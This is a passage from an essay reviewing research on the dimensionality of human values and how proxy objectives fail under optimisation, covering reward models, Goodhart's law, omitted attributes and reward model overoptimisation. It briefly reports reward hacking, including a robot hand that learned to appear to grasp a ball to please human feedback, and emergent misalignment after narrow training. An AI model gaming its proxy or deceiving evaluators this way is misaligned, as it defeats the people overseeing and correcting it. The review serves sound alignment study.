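In reply, the commenter described where the rest of that knowledge might be. Suppose that $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is the goodness direction, and $W$ is a table of weights in the next layer. Moving the state by an amount $a$ along $v$ changes what that layer computes from $Wh$ to

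$$W(h + a v) = Wh + a\,Wv.$$

The setting $a$ is a single number, but $Wv$ is a long list of numbers that links goodness to other concepts the model has learned. The model's concept of goodness consists of those links, across all its layers. The commenter suggested estimating the length of a concept's description by measuring the fraction of a model's weights that deal with that concept.

Anyone who gives this reply can no longer infer that a concept is simple because a model represents it with one direction. In a model with eight billion weights and 4,096 numbers in its internal state, storing the direction takes about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Storing the whole model takes eight gigabytes at one byte per weight, about a million times as much. The knowledge of goodness that the direction relies on could take up a large or small part of the model's weights.

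The commenter's fallback guess, that a few components account for most moral judgements, may be right about the number of statistical dimensions, but a single component could still summarise many separate attributes. If the people in a model's training data who sabotage code also tend to lie and admire tyrants, one component will predict all three traits, even though the traits are separate.

The direction may also be cruder than human morality. Most people who learn that a programmer writes insecure code don't conclude that he wants to enslave humanity. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that training on examples doesn't restrict a model to inferences that people would find reasonable. When someone asks the model to explain a choice, it usually gives a sensible explanation. It must therefore represent more distinctions than its behaviour after narrow training shows, so the single direction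 can't be all that it has learned about morality.

### Where one set of weights fails

A standard reward model gives each answer a single score that applies to everyone. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that people's pooled choices may not fit any such scores. In the paper's example, people comparing three answers to one prompt prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

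Under the Bradley-Terry model, two-to-one odds require a gap of 0.69 between scores. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A at those odds, the three gaps add up, and A would have to score 2.08 more than itself, which is impossible. The best-fitting single reward scores all three equally and predicts even odds for every choice.

Three perfectly consistent residents can produce this pattern. Suppose that each always picks whichever answer has the higher score in her row.

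| Resident | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Beth | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the same cycle as in the puzzle of the three flats, with residents in place of standards. It comes from pooling the residents' preferences, so it isn't evidence that a person lacks a value function. Carla's scores are the sum of Ann's and Beth's with the signs reversed, so a personalised model needs only two shared dimensions to represent all three women exactly. The cycle therefore isn't evidence of many dimensions either.

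Pooled choices may not fit a single reward even when they contain no cycle. If people prefer A to B and B to C by odds of two to one each, the Bradley-Terry model implies odds of four to one for A over C, meaning 80% of choices between them favor A. If the real figure is 70%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly, but scores can still rank the answers correctly, so the mismatch is a much smaller problem for a proxy than a cycle is.

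Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error has two parts. One arises when the embedding treats different answers as the same, and the other when the remaining pooled choices don't fit any single score. In tests on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, richer embeddings reduced the first part and increased the second. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

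That number does not measure the dimension of people's preferences. A reward model with a richer embedding can always reproduce the scores it gave with a simpler one, so its lowest achievable error never rises. In the example with three answers, Dong and colleagues compare an embedding that can't distinguish A from C with one that can. The lowest total error is the same for both, and only the split between its two parts changes. If the total rises again at high dimensions, the cause must be something besides the cycles, such as limits on the scores or an imperfect fit.

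People may also weigh qualities differently from one prompt to the next. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that which qualities matter, and how much, depends on the prompt and the two answers being compared. For a factual question, accuracy matters far more than politeness. But when someone wants help comforting a friend who has lost his job, an answer that suggests telling him to stay positive can fail because it dismisses his feelings. A reward model trained on both kinds of prompt may learn an average that suits neither. For instance, if the preferred answers in its data are usually detailed, it may reward detail even where it doesn't matter.

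This framework is theoretical, and Wang and colleagues don't test how much the weights vary. It is also milder than Dancy's particularism. The weights can't fall below zero, so a quality can stop mattering but can't count against an answer.

A reward model with one fixed $w$ can still reward different qualities for different prompts, because the embedding depends on the prompt too. One number in the embedding might be high for accurate answers to factual questions, and another for gentle answers to sad ones. The count of directions by Luo and colleagues can't detect this sensitivity to context, because it is in the features instead of the weights, so a low count is compatible with contextualism.

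A related problem is that a model can predict a choice for the wrong reason, and Wang and colleagues provide evidence of this. They asked language models to pick the better of two answers and explain why, and compared the explanations with those of human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed explanation for about 26% of its correct picks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for about 34%. Both models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the explanations, including its own, and a check against 49 hand-labelled examples suggests that it was right about 90% of the time. An explanation can also differ from an annotator's without being bad.

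When a model chooses between only two options, it can often be right by luck or by relying on something trivial. High accuracy, including that of low-dimensional models, therefore doesn't establish that a proxy responds to the same attributes as people do.

### What the model already knows

All of these methods depend on a language model whose concepts resemble people's. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested how much this resemblance matters. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate each action on ten scales, including honesty and fairness. They also collected ratings of how similar each pair of actions was from people, 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT.

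Next, they gave each model's similarity ratings to a simple learning program, which chose among 25 of the actions and received the average human rating of each choice as its reward. If it got a low reward for stealing sweets, for example, it would also avoid actions rated as similar. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The programs whose similarity ratings were closer to people's earned more reward and chose fewer harmful actions, both while learning and afterwards. On the scale for how difficult an action is, however, human-like similarity ratings made no significant difference on the new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends on each person's abilities. In simulations, they also gradually scrambled a perfect set of similarity ratings. Learning got steadily worse, and eventually using the ratings was worse than ignoring them.

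This supports part of the natural abstraction argument, that values are easier to learn for a system that already shares people's concepts. But Wynn and colleagues averaged 20 people's ratings on each scale, so the program never had to learn one person's values. The raters were English speakers in the United States, and all 50 actions came from a single category about justice. People from another culture might group the actions differently, and then the same similarity ratings could slow learning.

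The bottleneck post's author suggests that low-dimensional values could be why constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a short list of written principles, works better than expected. Shared concepts offer another explanation. A short list may be enough because the model has already learned what words like "harmful" cover. If so, the list is a short description of what people want only for a reader who has learned the language.

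### Which kind of "few" the studies measure

The table sorts the evidence by the three senses of "few". Most of the evidence concerns the statistical dimension of a dataset or of a model's internal activity.

| Evidence | Sense of "few" | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Statistical dimension | One mixed dataset, with some choices made by GPT |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues | Statistical dimension, with the number set in advance | Human choices about dilemmas and films |
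| Chaudhury | Statistical dimension of a model's activity | One small model and 80 pairs of answers |
| Emergent misalignment | Statistical dimension of a model's activity | Language models after narrow training |
| Dong and colleagues | None directly, since they test whether one score fits a group | Pooled choices about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Number of attributes, without a count | A theory of how people judge answers |
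| Wynn and colleagues | Description length, indirectly | Average ratings of 50 actions by Americans |

None of these studies measures how many attributes a person's value function responds to, and datasets of chatbot answers are poorly suited to finding those attributes. In the tradeoff study by Benjamin and colleagues, parents valued their children's health above everything else. When a resident chooses between two answers to a question about rats, the answers may differ in accuracy, length and tone, but her choice doesn't affect her children's health. A reward model could therefore predict all her choices and still give no weight to their health, which she cares about most.

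## What the mathematics of proxies says about each view

How well a proxy holds up under optimisation depends on how many things people value, how those things combine, what errors the proxy makes, and what is physically possible. Simple models can vary these factors one at a time.

### One latent variable, several indicators

The few-variables view does best when people value a single latent variable and several indicators measure it. Suppose one indicator correlates with the latent variable at 0.8, and both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A city chooses one of thousands of plans, and its choice scores 3 on the indicator, higher than all but about one plan in 740. On average, such a plan will score 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, on the latent variable.

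Now suppose that the city has five such indicators:

$$x_i = 0.8f + e_i,$$

where $f$ is the latent variable and each error $e_i$ has a variance of 0.36. If the errors are independent, averaging the indicators cuts the error variance to 0.072. The average then correlates with $f$ at 0.95, and a plan three standard deviations up on the average will score about 2.84 on $f$. A perfect measure would give 3.

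Shared errors remove much of this gain. The last column of the table shows the results when half of each indicator's error variance comes from one common source, such as respondents' mood.

| Number of indicators | Latent score, independent errors | Latent score, half the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 2.59 |
| Unlimited | 3.00 | 2.65 |

Factor analysis wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would treat the shared mood as part of the latent variable. These figures also apply only to choosing among existing plans. If the city raised the indicators directly, the latent variable might not change at all, as in the example of Somerville's sleep ratings.

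Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the bell-curve case more generally, and let the error depend on the goal. They write the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus an error. If $G$ has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and the two have covariance $c$, then the average goal among states above a high threshold $m$ is roughly

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

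For the single indicator above, $G$ is $0.8f$, so $a$ is 0.64, $b$ is 0.36 and $c$ is 0. When $m$ is 3, the formula gives 1.92 for $G$, and dividing by 0.8 gives 2.4 for the latent variable $f$, as before. The goal keeps rising with the proxy as long as the goal varies more than the error.

Yet the correlation between the proxy and the goal shrinks towards zero among the selected states. In the example, it is 0.8 across all plans but about 0.33 among plans that score above 3. Those plans have similar scores, so the scores mostly don't reflect the differences in their real value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, because the goal still rises even though the proxy has nearly stopped distinguishing good states from better ones.

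### Errors with heavy tails

Huge errors are almost impossible if errors follow a bell curve, but real errors often don't. Suppose a city scores 10,000 plans perfectly, except that typing errors raise the scores of ten random plans by ten standard deviations each. Score and value still correlate at 0.95 across all the plans, and the hundred highest-scoring plans are about 2.4 standard deviations above average in value. But the ten highest-scoring plans are the ones with typing errors, and on average they are no better than a plan picked at random.

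An error has a heavy tail when very large values are rare but not vanishingly so. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows how the tail affects selection when the error is independent of the goal. In its example, the goal is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With exponentially distributed errors, harder selection raises the average goal until it levels off. With power-law errors, which have heavier tails, the average goal rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average under random choice.

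The fall has a simple cause. A plan with a low goal needs a large error to pass the threshold, and with a power law, an error that has to be large tends to overshoot by a lot. If the density of errors falls off as $x^{-\beta}$, a plan with goal $g$ that passes the threshold $m$ has an expected score of

$$m + \frac{m-g}{\beta-2}.$$

When $m$ is 3 and $\beta$ is 3.5, worthless plans that pass have an average score of 5, compared with 4.33 for perfect plans that pass. Among passing plans, a higher score therefore suggests a worse plan.

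El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from this. If proxy and goal correlate at $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ can be counterproductive. Under this rule, the top 14% can be selected safely at a correlation of 0.99, while selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Using the indicator that correlates at 0.8, the city could safely discard only the worst quarter of the plans.

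The rule is too pessimistic for many cases. Selection can go much further when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. If the goal and the error both have heavy tails, so that a few plans are extraordinarily good, trouble may start much later. In one example, it began only once selection had narrowed to about one option in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes more accurate under harder selection, because an extreme score then probably belongs to an extraordinary plan. The safety of searching hard therefore depends on how value is distributed among the options, which the number of latent variables doesn't determine.

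Errors that depend on the goal can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal is lower. Selecting for the proxy then favours the worst states, because extreme errors are more common there, and the average value of the goal falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a milder version, in which the goal can't go below zero and low goals tend to come with large errors. As the threshold $m$ rises, the average goal shrinks roughly as $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ now measures how quickly large errors become rare. At a threshold of ten times $\eta$, this factor is about 0.01 if $b$ is 3 and 0.0001 if $b$ is 5. A lighter tail therefore does more harm, the reverse of what happens with independent errors. They call this the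 strong form of Goodhart's law, meaning that the goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for any case in which further selection does harm.

Using several indicators can still help. Averaging five independent scores would shrink a ten-point typing error in one of them to two points, and taking the median would remove it unless at least three of the five had errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining metrics might weaken Goodhart's law, but they leave the analysis to later work.

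Optimisation can also produce heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever she has already seen. The proxy estimates her satisfaction on the assumption that her tastes are about ten times as firm as they are. Across 100,000 versions of the system, which differ only in how far they adjust each recommendation, proxy and goal correlate at 0.8. The version with the best proxy score, 61,099, scores 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any version is 56,539. The model has only one adjustable number and one thing of value, so it shows that having few variables is not enough to make a proxy safe, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard it as strong evidence about real systems.

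### Leaving an attribute out

If people value several things, a proxy can also fail by leaving some of them out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who cares about $L$ attributes and gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J$ of them. Her value function $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a lower bound.

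"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 7 each, and none can go below zero. The sum of the four is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the sum climbs to 20, when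 all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which optimising a proxy can make things arbitrarily bad. For every level $u$, the states that satisfy both $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ must form a compact set, which here means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. If this holds, optimisation will make the final utility arbitrarily low, whatever the proxy leaves out, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. One way to meet the condition is for each further increase in an attribute to add less utility, or require more resources, than the last.

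They propose changing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as how much value rises per unit of resources when the attribute increases slightly. On the website, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designer's proxy is the right one to begin with. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the designer should stop. The guarantee holds only for small steps by a robot that doesn't waste resources.

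### When an omission makes things worse

The philosopher Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts that optimisation drives omitted attributes to their lower bounds, but argues that the compactness condition doesn't identify when this is harmful. Suppose that a person cares equally about happiness, $x$, and beauty, $y$, so the value of a state is $x + y$. Neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to

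$$2^x + 2^y \le 20.$$

The best possible state has happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$) both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A proxy that counts only happiness ends with $y$ at 0 and $x$ at 4.25, because $2^{4.25} + 2^0$ is about 20. If the person started at (3, 3), her total has dropped from 6 to 4.25. If she started at (2, 2), it has risen from 4 to 4.25. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether she gains or loses. She gains in the second case because beauty can't fall below 0, and the theorem guarantees harm only when lower bounds are low enough.

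Neth also thinks the condition excludes too much. It can't hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Rescaling the values of all the states to fit between 0 and 1, without changing their order, imposes such a limit, but the person still has the same reasons to object to a world without beauty.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state that is best overall has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. Optimising the proxy then can't lead to a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound now, and every possible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Complete optimisation then leaves people worse off than they started. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

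Actual Balance is the more useful test, because one can apply it to a single attribute without knowing the whole value function. Suppose a proxy for Somerville leaves out clean water. Probably nothing else the city could offer would make up for having none, so Actual Balance holds, and optimising the proxy to the limit would be a disaster. If the proxy leaves out only the colour of the lamp posts, Actual Balance almost certainly fails, because even with the ugliest possible colour, the city could still be better than it is today.

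The path to the final state also matters. From (2, 2), an optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings the total to 6. It then gives up all the beauty for another 0.25 of happiness. Stopping it early would have kept most of the benefit. Neth recommends stopping when things start to get worse, though he admits that the effects may show up late or have another cause. He is less convinced by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plan to keep updating the proxy, because it requires measuring every attribute, and someone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

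The same example shows how optimisation can reverse a correlation. Suppose every city observed so far has equal happiness and beauty, from (1, 1) to (3, 3), so happiness alone ranks the cities perfectly. None has reached the resource limit. Once an optimiser reaches it, more happiness requires less beauty, and the perfect positive correlation turns into a negative one. Neth suggests this is one reason correlations disappear under optimisation.

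### How attributes combine

The number of attributes people value tells us less about the damage from an omission than how those attributes combine. The following arithmetic is only illustrative. Suppose that value is a weighted sum,

$$U(s) = \sum_i w_i s_i,$$

and that the squares of the attributes can add up to at most a fixed amount, so the possible states fill a ball. If a proxy leaves out some attributes and weights the rest correctly, maximising it attains a share of the best possible value equal to

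$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of the included } w_i^2}{\text{sum of all } w_i^2}}.$$

A proxy that includes 95% of the squared weight therefore attains about 97.5% of the maximum, whether it omits one of twenty equally weighted attributes or a hundred of two thousand. A proxy that omits half the squared weight still attains 71%, which is why the website kept 14.1 out of 20.

If value is the product of the attributes instead of their sum, a proxy can include 1,999 of 2,000 attributes and value will still fall to zero if the omitted one does. A product of two attributes would be just as fragile, but people are less likely to forget one of two.

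The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and it ranks all states with positive attributes in the same order as the product, so we can't conclude that sums are safe and products dangerous. The danger depends on how much people lose as an attribute approaches its minimum. With a plain weighted sum, the last litre of clean water is worth no more than any other, whereas with a sum of logarithms, each halving of the supply causes the same loss. The survey by Benjamin and colleagues gives some evidence against the plain sum, since people with lower levels of many aspects valued an improvement in them more. But they asked about changes of at most eight points, so their data provide little evidence about what happens near zero.

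How well a proxy works also depends on which outcomes are possible. In another of Neth's examples, $x + y$ can be at most 5, value is $x + 2y$, and the proxy counts only $y$. Maximizing this proxy gives the best result even though it ignores $x$, because value is highest when all the resources go to $y$. A proxy that counted only $x$ would attain half the maximum. When resources convert into each attribute at a constant rate and value is a weighted sum, a proxy needs to include only the attribute that gives the most value per unit of resources.

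This arithmetic weakens the usual arguments on both sides, because the number of things people value doesn't establish how well a proxy will work if it omits some of them. A proxy with 190 of a pluralist's 200 separate values might not fail badly, and even if someone reduces the list to five, a proxy with four of them might be far from good enough.

### How much information a safe objective needs

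A short description of human values could help if it contained everything people care about. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits of information about a designer's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their safety threshold is no higher than what the designer could get from a policy chosen without any information. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does no harm, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective might rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

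Their lower bound has the form

$$\text{bits} \ge \frac{D}{p}.$$

Here $D$ is the information needed to do better than a random objective would, which in typical cases grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. $p$ is the highest chance that any particular outcome will be attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so she needs a contingency plan that lists roughly $1/p$ safe ones. Suppose safety means an average value of 0.5 where the best possible is 1, and a random objective achieves about 0.01. Then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

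The bound assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Anyone who thinks values depend on a few attributes will reject that assumption, since two futures with the same health, freedom and friendship would then be about equally good. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups, where every outcome in a group has the same value. They argue that grouping won't help much, assuming the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

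Suppose instead that each group contains a million outcomes, each with its own independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A group will then contain at least one attainable outcome 63% of the time, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 4. Real outcomes probably fall somewhere between these two assumptions. The theorem is therefore a strong result about values with no pattern, but the two sides disagree about whether human values are like that.

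Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others, then for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure is better than having no information. The proof doesn't specify which proxy or how much pressure.

### Spikes

Testing a proxy on a large sample of states does not rule out these problems. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a test that an agent must pass before it is deployed. On a randomly drawn state, the probability that its value function differs from people's by more than $\alpha$ must be below $\beta$. They prove that however small $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, some proxy passes the test even though optimising it without limit drives true value to its minimum.

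This happens even in a world with one dimension. Suppose that a state is a point between 0 and 1 and that its true value is its position, so 0 is the worst state and 1 the best. Suppose also that a proxy copies the true value but never goes above 0.99, except in a thin spike at the bottom of the range, where it drops from 1 at the worst state to its normal level within a thousandth of the line. The proxy is then highest at the worst state, yet it differs from the true value by more than 0.01 on only about one state in a thousand. A researcher who tests a hundred random states will miss the spike about 90% of the time, and if she tests more, she will still probably miss a thin enough spike.

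This is consistent with the earlier point that a proxy within $\varepsilon$ of the value function in every possible state loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The spike violates that condition because the proxy is wrong by 1 at the worst state. Testing random states can show that the proxy is close in most of them, but an optimiser searches for the exceptions.

The failure can come with little warning. One way to model an optimiser is to make the probability of each state proportional to $e^{kg}$, where $g$ is the proxy and $k$ the optimisation pressure. In the example, the average true value is 0.50 without any pressure, 0.99 when $k$ is 100 and still 0.97 when $k$ is 500, but only 0.07 when $k$ is 1,200. A quantiliser that picked at random from the top 5% of states by proxy score would land in the spike about once in a thousand tries. Its average true value would be about 0.97, however much computing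 power it had.

With a finite number of states, the test can in principle be strict enough, but only barely. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, and one of the four settings makes two trains crash. If an agent can pass the test despite a mistake about one setting in four, it can pass while thinking the crash is the best outcome. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, and a mistake about any one of them could be fatal.

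These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe the spiked proxy as "not particularly natural". They expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, and a narrow spike at exactly the worst state is an odd thing to learn by accident. But learned functions can have other kinds of error in states unlike their training data, and an optimiser can do harm even if the spike isn't at the very worst state. Estimating how likely that is would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce, which the theorems don't address.

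Using several proxies could also help. If two proxies have spikes in different places, ranking states by the lower of their two scores removes both spikes. This somewhat supports the natural abstraction view, which holds that different kinds of evidence about people should lead to similar estimates of what they value. Ranking this way fails if both proxies learned the same spike from the same data.

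### Including everything, but weighing it wrongly

Cross and colleagues also study tradeoff proxies, which are much safer than subset proxies in one respect. Maximising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling.

But optimizing a tradeoff proxy may lead to any point on the frontier, including the one people like least. Cross and colleagues prove that if the set of possible states is bounded, every point on the frontier maximizes some tradeoff proxy. In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve more people, or buy good ones and serve fewer. Some tradeoff proxies lead it to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction altogether, even though those proxies all count satisfaction as good.

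Suppose that the restaurant's owner values meals and satisfaction equally, in suitable units, and that the limit on them is the same as in Neth's example. The table shows where the agent ends up if its proxy is a weighted sum that overweights meals to varying degrees.

| Weight on meals, relative to satisfaction | Meals | Satisfaction | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
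| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If the proxy gives meals twice the weight it should, the restaurant loses less than 3% of the attainable value. The weight would have to be wrong by a factor of 19 to do as much damage as leaving satisfaction out. This is reassuring for anyone who thinks that values have few attributes, because once the proxy includes every attribute, the main errors left are in the weights.

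The reassurance depends on the frontier being curved. Cross and colleagues mention a case where true value is $2a + b$ and the proxy is $a + 2b$. If $a$ and $b$ have a fixed total, true value is highest when the total is all $a$. Maximizing the proxy makes it all $b$, which yields half the possible value. If the sum of their squares is fixed instead, maximizing the same proxy yields 80%. Maximizing a tradeoff proxy can lead to the lowest true value of any possible state, and not just the lowest on the frontier, only if the set of possible states has a peculiar shape, such as a tilted rhombus. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural.

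### What each view predicts

In the contextualist example, suppose that frankness is worth 1 among friends and −1 at funerals, and that someone fits a proxy to friends and then maximises frankness everywhere. If one occasion in ten is a funeral, the average result is 0.8, compared with 0.9 for being frank among friends and tactful at funerals. If half the occasions are funerals, the proxy fails because the mix of settings has changed, and the average is 0, compared with 0.5 for being tactful at the funerals.

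Optimisation can itself cause such a change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that developers usually test an algorithm on a fixed set of data, but once deployed, it alters the world that produces later data. Developers may therefore learn little about the new setting from testing the proxy in the old one. The table below treats strong selection and a change of setting separately, but in practice the first will often cause the second.

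| View | Weak selection | Strong selection | Change of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few attributes | The proxy tracks value, and averaging several indicators improves it | Moderate losses from wrong weights if the proxy covers every attribute and the frontier is curved, but severe ones if errors have heavy tails | New weights are enough |
| Few drives, many learned wants | A proxy built from reward signals works, because the wants grew out of those signals | The optimiser satisfies the signals and neglects the wants | The proxy fails where signals and wants come apart |
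| Values are natural abstractions | Proxies built from different evidence agree | Proxies come apart when an optimiser raises one of them, unless they share its errors | Concepts carry over, though weights may not if only the inputs to values are natural |
| Many fixed values | The proxy works while the attributes rise together | Omitted attributes fall to their lower bounds, with damage that depends on how values combine | The proxy fails where an omitted attribute varies, and adding that attribute repairs it |
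| Values depend on context | The proxy works in the setting where someone fitted it | The optimiser may create situations in which a weight has the wrong sign | The proxy fails without any optimisation, and one set of weights can't repair it |

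## How proxies for value have fared when optimised

When developers optimise a language model hard against a learned proxy, the quality of its answers, as judged by a separate measure, often rises at first and then falls. Averaging several proxies softens the fall but doesn't reliably prevent it, because the proxies share some of their mistakes. Outside AI, national income closely tracks a broader measure of welfare as long as researchers only compare countries with one another. A school test in Kentucky became a much worse proxy once the state began rewarding schools for higher scores.

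### A rise and then a fall

Researchers who want to test how far a reward model can be optimised have to check many answers against what people want, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned to predict its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

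One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-$n$ this is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 answers gives only 5.9. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-$n$ follows

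$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is how fast the score rises at first and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors catch up. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. If the peak came at the best of 19 answers, for instance, the best of about 8,100 would be no better than a random one. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning the score also rises and falls, but $\beta\log d$ replaces $\beta d$.

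Independent bell-curve noise would only slow the rise, so it can't explain the fall. The errors must either have heavy tails or, as Gao and colleagues mostly suspect, depend on the kind of answer. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy would keep rewarding length even after extra length stopped helping.

The labels contained no noise either, because the gold model always chose the answer it scored higher. A proxy can therefore fail in this way even when it learns from one consistent judge, so the fall is not evidence that people's values are many or change with context. The fall does count against the hope that optimising a decent proxy will, at worst, bring smaller gains than expected. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, as would be expected on any view.

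The gold model is itself a learned proxy for human judgement. A fall in its score shows that two networks' scores have diverged, but people might have started to dislike the answers earlier, later or not at all. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball, behaviour that a gold model trained on that feedback would have scored highly.

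### Newer models and other measures

The same pattern appears when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the general shape.

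Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how the highest gold score depends on $M$, the number of comparisons the proxy learns from. In a simplified model, they proved that the average gain in gold score can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

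where $\sigma$ is the spread of gold scores, $K$ is the permitted divergence and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain point, then, more optimisation can't help without more data, and more data helps very slowly. If $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%.

The experiments agreed with this quite well, with a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explaining 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold scores, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. Like Marklund and colleagues' bound, the model assumes that the values of different answers are independent. If value instead depends on a few attributes, a modest number of comparisons should be enough to learn their weights, and the curve should then flatten.

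The good fit is still weak evidence against that view. A curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and slightly better in two of the noisy settings. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. The proxy may have kept improving because the added prompts covered new subjects, such as code and mathematics, and not because the extra comparisons revealed more of what the gold model rewards. The gold standard is still a network, despite the newer models, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

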